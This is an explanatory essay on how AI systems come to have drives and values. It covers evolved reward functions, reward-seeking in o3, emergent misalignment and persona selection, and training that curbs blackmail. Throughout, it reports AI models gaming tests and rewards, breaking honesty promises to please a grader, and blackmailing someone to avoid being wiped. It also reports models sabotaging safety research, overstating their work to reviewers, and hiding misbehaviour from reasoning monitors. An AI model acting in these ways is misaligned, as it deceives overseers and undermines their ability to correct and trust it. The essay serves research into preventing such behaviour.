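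Language models have since provided harder tests. They often cheat, for example by writing code that passes the automated checks without solving the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The trained model cheated more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent.

Turner argued in 2025 that such cheating doesn't refute him, because finding an unintended way to do a task is different from wanting the reward signal itself. He cited a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic rewarded a model for increasingly serious kinds of cheating and then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote it in well under one percent of about 33,000 trials.

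But he also withdrew part of his 2022 argument. He had assumed that an agent would not think about reward early in training, so nothing could strengthen such thoughts. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before it receives any reward. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce an AI that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task and tries to manipulate the reward signal.

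Another experiment from 2025 supports his view that the thoughts behind a rewarded action matter. Ariana Azarbal, Turner and a colleague prompted a model to cheat on programming problems, discarded the answers that cheated, and trained it on the honest ones without the prompt. The model then cheated more than before. Figures added to *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* show that half of the reasoning behind the honest answers mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. The training may have strengthened this focus on the tests along with the honest answers. It may also have passed on subtler traces of the original prompt, since much of the reasoning looked innocent.

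The most direct evidence against Turner's original picture comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader (the program that scores the model's answers) rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

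| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

By late in training, a new belief about the grader made a very large difference to the model's behavior. It should have made little difference if past rewards had simply left the model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks. Still, the experiment doesn't show whether the model follows the grader because it wants approval or because approval serves some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The promise task also didn't test whether the model would tamper with its reward, which is part of Turner's prediction.

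Turner's account of how reward works can explain the change in o3. If a model thinks about its grader while solving a problem and then receives a reward, training strengthens those thoughts too. Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

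## Evolving drives in simulation

Turner's plan for a diamond-loving AI leaves engineers to choose what triggers reward. People's drives evolved without anyone choosing them. Ancestors whose inborn rewards led to useful behaviour left more offspring, so those rewards spread. Some researchers simulate this process on a computer. They give simulated agents different reward functions and let each agent learn from its own for a lifetime through ordinary reinforcement learning. Between lifetimes, an outer search updates the reward functions, favouring those whose agents fared best.

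### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward function as the one whose learners achieve the highest fitness on average. Fitness here is a score that stands in for reproductive success, such as the amount of food eaten. In symbols:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

r is a candidate reward function, h is everything that happens in a lifetime of learning from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime. E means the average over the environments an agent might be born into. The agent learns only from r and never receives F.

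*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a very simple world where making r the same as F fails. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps in three short corridors. A worm lies at the end of one of them, but the bird can detect it only from the same square. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten, so making r the same as F means rewarding the bird for eating.

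The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model takes no account of where the bird has just looked. Its reward has two parts:

reward = a·(1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b·(1 − 1/c)

c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately earns no novelty reward, because 1 − 1/1 = 0, while repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9 × b.

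| Reward function | a | b | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating gets stuck because its model predicts food where it found food before, but the next worm is always somewhere else. Under the best reward function, an action the bird has not taken for ten steps earns a reward of 0.89, six times as much as eating, so the bird keeps patrolling the corridors and finds far more worms. It still needs some reward for eating, or it would ignore the worms it found.

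The sizes of rewards and penalties also matter. In one simulated world from the 2009 paper, only eating counts towards fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and some agents with a stronger motive to drink didn't eat often enough.

In another of their worlds, closed boxes contained food only in the second half of an agent's life. The best reward function made opening boxes slightly less unpleasant than doing anything else while hungry, so agents played with the boxes from the start and were ready when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues think evolution probably made play and exploration rewarding for a similar reason.

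The boxes stay in the same corners throughout a lifetime but move between lifetimes. The reward function captures the fact that food comes in boxes, which is true in every lifetime, and each agent learns where its own boxes are. The woman who ordered the almond cake likewise inherited a liking for sugar and learned the way to the bakery.

These rewards compensate for the agents' limitations. An agent that could observe everything and had unlimited time to learn would do just as well if eating were its only reward. A reward function evolved for simple learners may therefore work badly for a much more capable one. The search also takes a lot of computation. In the boxes experiment, the researchers tried 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments each, or 10.8 million lifetimes, to set seven numbers for an agent on a grid of 36 squares.

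### Creatures that inherit their goals

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved inborn goals in simulated creatures that looked for food and avoided predators. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the experiment. Each creature had two small neural networks. One scored how good the current situation was, and its weights stayed fixed from birth. The other chose movements, starting from inherited weights that learning then changed. The learning signal was the change in the score. If a step away from a plant lowered the score from 0.7 to 0.4, the signal was −0.3 and the creature became less likely to repeat that step. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, passing on both sets of inherited weights with mutations.

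Populations that both evolved and learned survived longest. Those that only learned survived almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. In the early generations, the genes for scoring food as good hardly varied, presumably because creatures needed them to learn to approach food. Later, approaching food became inborn, and the scoring genes began to vary. This suggests that an inherited goal can decay once behaviour no longer depends on it.

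Ackley and Littman published few of their settings and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt their simulated world and ran 4,000 populations of each kind for up to 2,000 steps.

| Type of population | Average steps before extinction or the end of the run |
| --- | --- |
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
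| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution added only 6 percent to what learning achieved, and evolution alone did worse than random movement. Changing the learner made more difference. Creatures controlled by short lists of weighted rules survived for 1,149 steps with learning alone and 1,277 with both learning and evolution. Good goals may take more than 2,000 steps to evolve, so the experiment is a weak test of what a longer search could find.

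### Evolving a concern for others

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried to evolve cooperation in two games for five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy picking ruins the orchard. Each apple is worth one point. The agents learned from their own points plus an inborn social reward:

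reward = own points + u(recent points of all five players)

A tiny neural network calculated u, and its weights evolved.

| Social reward | Partners | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Random | About 0 points for the group in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Selected by the agent's own score | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Selected by the agent's own score | Similarly cooperative agents | Very good in both |
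| Shared by all five players and selected by the group's score | Random | About as good in both |

Selecting agents by their own success mostly left them selfish, as evolutionary theory predicts for creatures that meet at random. Grouping cooperative agents together did not help without the social reward, so both were necessary. In the game Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' success rewarding. A more complicated rule evolved in Harvest, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from picking too much. A form of sympathy that works in one environment may therefore be wrong for another.

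These agents received exact information about each other's points, a shortcut Yoshida and Man also used in their experiment on artificial empathy. Wang and colleagues did not write the social reward by hand, but they did choose the group's total score as the measure of fitness, because an outer search still needs someone to define success.

### Recent searches

Language models have made it easier to search for reward functions. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, in which GPT-4 writes reward functions as code, receives the results of training simulated robots on them, and writes improved versions. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. Each task came with a measure of success, which is much easier to write for opening a drawer than for being kind. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues used an outer search to find a better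 learning rule for game-playing agents, but the rewards still came from the games.

Other researchers evolve behaviour without a reward function. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes a study that varied simulated agents' senses and the size of their world. The largest world held tens of thousands of agents. Such work has produced predation and foraging by sight, and some behaviours appear only in large populations.

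Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, claims to have evolved a drive. A controller with 20 adjustable numbers moves a simulated microbe around a dish. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When a controller expires, a mutated copy of a surviving one takes over the same body. The controllers receive no reward, but those that stay near food last longer and leave more copies.

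In one version of the dish, the microbe's time near food rose from 3 percent to between 68 and 86 percent as controllers evolved to use their sensors. When Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food sensors in another version, a controller that had stopped evolving steered away from the food, while an evolving population adapted. But in the simplest version, selection produced controllers that pushed constantly backward without using their sensors. Combined with a crude guidance system built into the microbe, this push held it just inside the feeding zone. Controllers that steered by their sensors could have done better, but the search converged on the constant push.

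By the definition used here, the controllers' behaviour is evolved but is not an evolved drive, because they have no inborn reward to learn from. Shkolnikov proposes joining a larger version, the "id", to a language model that would do the reasoning, but has not tested the combination. He also warns that a drive that persists between tasks could carry unwanted behaviour from one task to the next.

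### When the means become ends

Even a successful search can produce drives that later mislead agents. Suppose worms began to reappear wherever the bird had just eaten. A bird rewarded only for eating could stay and eat continually, but one that evolved to explore would keep leaving because it values novelty more than food. The human liking for sweetness misfires similarly with diet drinks.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a small error of this kind can ruin the result. Its example has three states, which could describe a robot cook. After each dinner, the robot waits an average of 98 minutes for more ingredients. It then spends a minute laying the table, which has a value of −1 to its owner, and a minute serving dinner, which has a value of 100. It can also keep laying the table indefinitely. Suppose the robot's reward function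 correctly assigns 100 to dinner but assigns 5, instead of −1, to each minute of laying the table.

| What the robot does | Value to the owner per minute | Robot's reward per minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits, lays the table once and serves dinner | (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 | (100 + 5)/100 = 1.05 |
| Lays the table for ever | −1 | 5 |

In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a robot that maximises its reward never serves another dinner, which is the worst possible outcome for its owner. They prove that, in this example, even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect if the final goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

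The confusion can arise when an AI learns a reward function from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards treats the choice as evidence of what she enjoys, even if she was thinking of later benefits. An assistant that made this mistake would cook her more vegetables instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

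Marklund and colleagues expect problems when the real goal is hard to reach often but a means to it is easy to repeat. Reproduction is an example, since a woman can have a baby at most about once a year but can have sex or eat something sweet far more often. For most of human history, sex and sweet food contributed to reproduction often enough, but contraception and sweeteners have made it easy to enjoy them without that result.

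### What contraception shows

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that AI training will also fail to instil its designers' goals. Natural selection has favoured successful reproduction for as long as there has been life, yet it produced people who understand this and still use contraception. They conclude that optimising a system for one result, however long and hard, need not make that result the system's goal. If so, an AI could perform well throughout training and then pursue a different goal once it had new options.

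Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that AI training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Evolution could change only the genome, which sets up a brain's rewards and learning rules, and it could not correct a person who started to want the wrong thing. AI training repeatedly adjusts the network itself in response to what the network does. Pope also argues that modern people learned to like ice cream as they grew up because eating it was rewarding. He denies that they are ancient people whose values failed in new surroundings. On his view, different experience produced different values, so the example shows little about how an AI will behave after its training ends.

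The address problem also applied to evolution, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. By contrast, a language model has already learned from text what its designers want by the time they begin to reward it.

Pope's reply weakens the analogy but doesn't refute the whole argument. Langosco's agent also learned from reward within something like a lifetime, and it still ran past the coin. Pope's objection hardly applies to a designer who evolves reward functions in simulation, because that process closely resembles evolution. People's use of contraception is good evidence that such a search can produce creatures indifferent to the score used to select them.

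Women in over half of all countries now have too few children to replace the population, though some people deny that evolution failed at all, since there are more than eight billion humans. Selection may eventually favour people who want children for their own sake, but that would take many generations, and the designers of a powerful AI might not get a second try.

### Selection among AI systems

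AI systems could also evolve without anyone intending it. Heylighen thinks existing language models lack the drives that would make this dangerous. In his account, which follows the psychologist Donald Campbell, an animal's drives are "vicarious selectors", or stand-ins for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the berry can kill it. Animals acquired such drives because they have to keep themselves alive. Language models produce text for others and have never had to maintain themselves, so he concludes that they have no urge to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

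In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue that the conditions for natural selection among AI systems are now emerging. Companies copy the systems when they deploy them, training introduces variation, and the systems compete for computing power. Behaviour that leads to more copies can spread even if no system wants to be copied.

Their mathematical model contains systems that spend resources on helping people and systems that spend everything on copying themselves. Helping can work like insurance, because copies of the same model can all fail together and people may choose to restore the helpful ones. Without the chance of being restored, helpful systems would seem bound to lose, especially if all AI systems share the benefits of a thriving human population.

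Suppose that in an ordinary month each selfish copy becomes three and each helpful copy becomes two. In one month out of four, a shared failure destroys every selfish copy, while people restore the helpful ones. Growth compounds, so the long-run monthly growth factor is (growth factor in an ordinary month)^0.75 × (growth factor in a failure month)^0.25.

| Share of copies that help | Growth in an ordinary month | Growth in a failure | Long-run growth per month |
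| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.71 |
| All | 2 | 1 | 1.68 |

Selection favours the mixture, in which three-quarters of the copies help. If people mistakenly restored half of the selfish copies as well, the best share of helpful copies would fall to zero. Lo and Zhao likewise find that helping disappears when people can't tell well enough which systems have helped them.

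It also disappears if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves, and it can disappear if they become so numerous that each gets too little human help. People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, since checking takes time and everyone shares the benefit. Even where selection continues to favour some helping, there may be too little for humanity to survive. In the model, however, if AI systems cannot recover without people, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI population, which keeps AI systems from driving humanity to extinction.

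Punishment deters selfish systems only if it is strong enough, but when it is too strong, faking helpfulness or escaping control can become more rewarding than helping. Bowen Baker and colleagues found something similar in 2025. When they heavily penalised a model for misbehaviour that showed in its written reasoning, the model learned to hide the misbehaviour.

These conclusions depend on simple assumptions about how AI systems reproduce. At present companies decide which models to copy and, unlike an animal's environment, can retrain or withdraw a model. But companies also compete for customers, so they may copy the systems that sell best whether or not they are good for people. In Lo and Zhao's model, good behaviour that depends on restrictions gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless people keep giving helpful systems an advantage.

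## Language models: values learned from human text

Before training, a language model has no drives. Its billions of adjustable numbers start out random, so it produces gibberish. Any values it develops must come from training, most of which uses text that people wrote.

During pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the right token a little more likely. Good predictions require some understanding of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pretrained continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. To do so, it needed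 some model of David's wants and Linda's knowledge.

Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining. Developers give the model good answers to imitate, or they score the answers it produces and train it to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. They aim to turn a program that can continue any text into one that reliably answers as a helpful assistant.

### How far the comparison with a brain goes

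Byrnes thinks the cortex learns from scratch by predicting what comes next, much as a language model does in pretraining. The scores used in fine-tuning resemble the rewards from the hypothalamus and brainstem, but the scores and rewards come at different times and from different kinds of sources.

| | Brain | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rewards | Before the baby has concepts | After the model has learned most of its concepts |
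| Source of reward | Inborn circuits that experience changes only slightly | People, a program or another model, which developers can replace |
| Reward in daily life or use | Continues until death | Normally none |

Once a language model is in use, nothing scores its answers, and its parameters normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. On Byrnes's theory, a woman who lies to a friend and sees his face fall feels displeasure produced by brain circuits, and she can't reason it away. A model that misleads a user gets no such signal. It may apologise if the user complains, but only because training left it with that tendency. Companies do collect users' ratings, but they use them to train later versions.

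Language models also acquire values in a way that brains don't. Byrnes argued in 2025 that pretraining turns what a model observes directly into what it does. A child who hears a neighbour swear learns that he swears, but whether she copies him depends on whether she wants to be like him. On this account, that wish comes from her social drives, which lead children to imitate people they admire. A model that reads the same swear words becomes more likely to produce them without needing any motive to imitate, because it writes by predicting text.

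### What the text supplies

Text evidently gives a model knowledge of human values. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. Models even learn ways of talking about wants they cannot have. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar.

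Testing whether text also affects conduct requires changing the text while keeping the rest of the training the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced about 9 percent of the text to remove most of its content about AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and lecture transcripts about AI systems facing important decisions, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

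The models then answered multiple-choice questions that offered an AI assistant a good and a bad action. One question asked whether an AI designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Questions that the invented documents covered | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
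| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI systems added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI systems added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and much of the difference remained after fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on added examples of good AI systems chose badly in 9 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can suppress a behaviour more easily if the model has already been trained on many examples of it.

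These questions come close to asking what an AI in a story would do. A model could answer them well because it had learned to expect AI characters to behave well, yet not behave well when doing tasks itself. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a harder test. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents about good AI systems, another on the same number about bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

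On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. On seven chat tests, the copies trained on documents about good and bad AI systems mostly scored similarly. The first was less inclined to blackmail, but the second showed more concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the models acted as agents, for instance on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three copies did equally well on average.

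Further reinforcement learning affected behavior more than the documents did. Scores rose on every chat test except the one for blackmail, so the further training did not generally make behavior worse. The result casts doubt on whether these particular documents have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show that training on reward corrupts a model.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic has had more success with different texts. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail people in invented scenarios. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that a man is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop the blackmail without simply teaching the model to pass the test.

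They first tried the obvious method, giving Claude Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios very similar to the ones they would test it on. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
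| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the first set of examples, the AI often just did its work and ignored the chance to misbehave, while in the second it explained why misbehaving would be wrong. The AI acted correctly in both sets, so the explanations must account for much of the improvement.

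The result of the training on advice is more surprising because the training differs so much from the tests. A user describes a dilemma, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the AI helps the user think it through. The AI faces no threat and has no tools. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, misconduct stayed at 19 percent.

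Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on advice improved the results of these audits, but training directly on temptations did not, even with 85 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Training on the test is therefore risky, because the model can then pass the test while most of the problem remains.

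In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents instead of conversations. The documents were texts about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts. The researchers don't know whether these psychological skills matter or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have the same effect.

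The experimental models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less often. This is some evidence that models that learn the constitution tend to act on it rather than only recite it, though more training on the documents could have improved recall and behavior separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that they had not fully taken on the character the documents described.

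Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about a statement of intended values before training them on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which statement the earlier texts were about. Examples of conduct fit more than one set of values, just as the rewards in Turner's plan fit both valuing diamonds and valuing whatever the engineers took for diamonds. In Heyes's account, adults likewise give children reasons as well as corrections.

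The benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which improved conduct further. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was not a hard test of whether the values would last. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

### Misconduct that spreads

A small amount of training can also make a model much worse. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money and argued that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious, compared with none of the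 original model's. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment".

The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Marks and colleagues explain both results with the persona selection model, the theory that a network learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Under this theory, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

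Suppose the odds are 999 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning and not malicious. Suppose also that a well-meaning assistant hides a security hole in one task out of 1,000, and a malicious one in every second task. Each example of a hidden hole then multiplies the odds by 0.001/0.5, or 1/500:

999 to 1 → about 2 to 1 → about 1 to 250

After two examples of insecure code that the user didn't ask for, the malicious character is much more likely than the other, and a malicious character would also give bad advice about money. But if the user did ask for insecure code, either character would supply it, so the example doesn't change the odds. Real training fits this account less neatly, since 6,000 examples produced malicious answers only some of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence is against treating fine-tuning purely as an update of these odds.

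In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found support for the theory inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each kind of advice made it broadly malicious. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

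They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activity into often interpretable features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled the misconduct. The most important one, the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions mostly stopped them from doing so.

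Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded bad advice. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model can hardly have learned a whole malicious character from scores alone, and must already have had something like one to draw on. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for its source by searching a million web documents for those that most strongly activated persona features of this kind in four other models. They found many stories of villains and domination.

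Other explanations are possible. Some researchers think the model responds to the intent that the training examples imply, and others look for the cause in the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that a model can learn to misbehave in only one area, but that general misconduct is a more stable and efficient solution for the network. It also cites a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict that the misconduct would spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer a question afterward. The result therefore depends partly on what the model was like before fine-tuning.

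Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that nobody has yet compared these explanations fairly, because each rests on different models and data. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with almost the same overall score could misbehave in different ways. This is hard to explain with any theory that attributes misbehavior to a single bad character, though a model trained on text about many kinds of bad character could have learned to imitate several.

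The effect may also be less robust than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues reversed the misconduct with about 200 harmless examples, which suggests that the model still had its better character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found an equally quick recovery, but much of it came from a difference in the length of the training answers. With the lengths equalised, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad conduct, and no internal sign reliably predicted the change.

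In a person, continuing rewards might limit such a spread. A mechanic who gives bad advice at work all day would probably not start recommending bank robbery to his friends. On Byrnes's theory, his brainstem would still make their distress unpleasant to him. A fine-tuned model has no such separate system. Tice and colleagues found that training on text about good AI systems did not prevent emergent misalignment, so that training did not provide a substitute.

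### Do the models have human values or only know them?

On one interpretation, a model trained on enough human writing has already learned human values, and developers need only select them. This would explain why training on three million tokens of advice could change how a model behaves under threat. It also fits an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In both cases, a description or small sample of a character brought out behavior that the training had not shown.

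Zador, Byrnes and others object that a model can represent human values without being motivated by them, just as a novelist can write a convincing saint without being one. Byrnes attributes most of language models' decent behaviour to imitation, and expects more reinforcement learning to weaken it. Human writing covers a limited range of situations, and a model that learns by trial and error can find strategies that no one has written about and that a decent person would not use.

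By Zador's own definition, though, a system cares about something if that thing changes its behaviour, and fine-tuning can produce this kind of caring. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would get a probability puzzle, and if it landed tails, Claude would have to help poison a city's water. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. In such tests, the version without fine-tuning gave the two about equal chances. Claude's preference affected its prediction even though it was continuing the user's message, not speaking as the Assistant.

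This result also complicates the idea that all of a model's goals belong to the character it plays. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network could have goals of its own. They note that networks have learned superhuman chess through reinforcement learning alone, with no human character to imitate, so more of this training could create new goals in language models too. They did not find that their theory became worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when companies greatly increased such training. In an online discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader suggested, drawing on the forecast *AI 2027*, that reinforcement learning might gradually distort the character instead of replacing it.

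The best evidence for the second interpretation is that OpenAI's o3, late in its reinforcement learning, kept or broke a promise largely depending on what it believed its grader would reward. It understood what honesty required, since it usually kept the promise when it believed the grader would reward that. But o3 had not yet had any safety training, so the result doesn't show how much such training would reduce this tendency.

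Everyday use provides weaker evidence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that overstate their achievements and write reports that mislead reviewers, sometimes even reviewers looking for that kind of cheating. Rewards for work that looks finished could produce this behaviour, but so could imitation of people, who also exaggerate what they have done. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

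Jack Lindsey, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic and helped write the case for persona selection, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is compatible with persona selection, because the network could contain a good character that training doesn't bring out in every situation. But it means that selecting values is harder than the term "selection" suggests.

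### An experiment that could separate the two views

Existing experiments have not directly tested the two views. Kutasov and colleagues used good documents, but followed them with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, but its documents had little effect on realistic conduct even before that training. A better experiment would start with training that clearly improves conduct, such as training on the advice and the constitutional documents, and then add large amounts of reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks.

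Researchers would need at least two groups of models, one in which honest work always earned the highest score and one in which cheating sometimes earned more. At regular intervals, they would ask each model which action was right in an unfamiliar situation, and separately see what it did in that situation when it could gain from the wrong action.

If training selects a character, the first group should keep behaving well however long training lasts, because nothing in that training suggests a bad character. If reinforcement learning erodes the values learned by imitation, even this group should behave worse over time, while still answering questions about ethics correctly. Both views predict worse behaviour in the second group, so the researchers would also tell some of those models that cheating was allowed. On the first view, this should keep the misconduct from spreading, because cheating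 with permission is little evidence of a bad character.

Some evidence on that last point already exists. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When they told it that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways. This favours persona selection, at least for the amount of training they used. The crucial comparison is still with the group that gets only honest rewards, over much longer training.

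The researchers could not rely on what the models wrote about their motives. Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore start aiming for a high score while its written reasoning looked the same, and the researchers would have to track features inside the network to notice the change.
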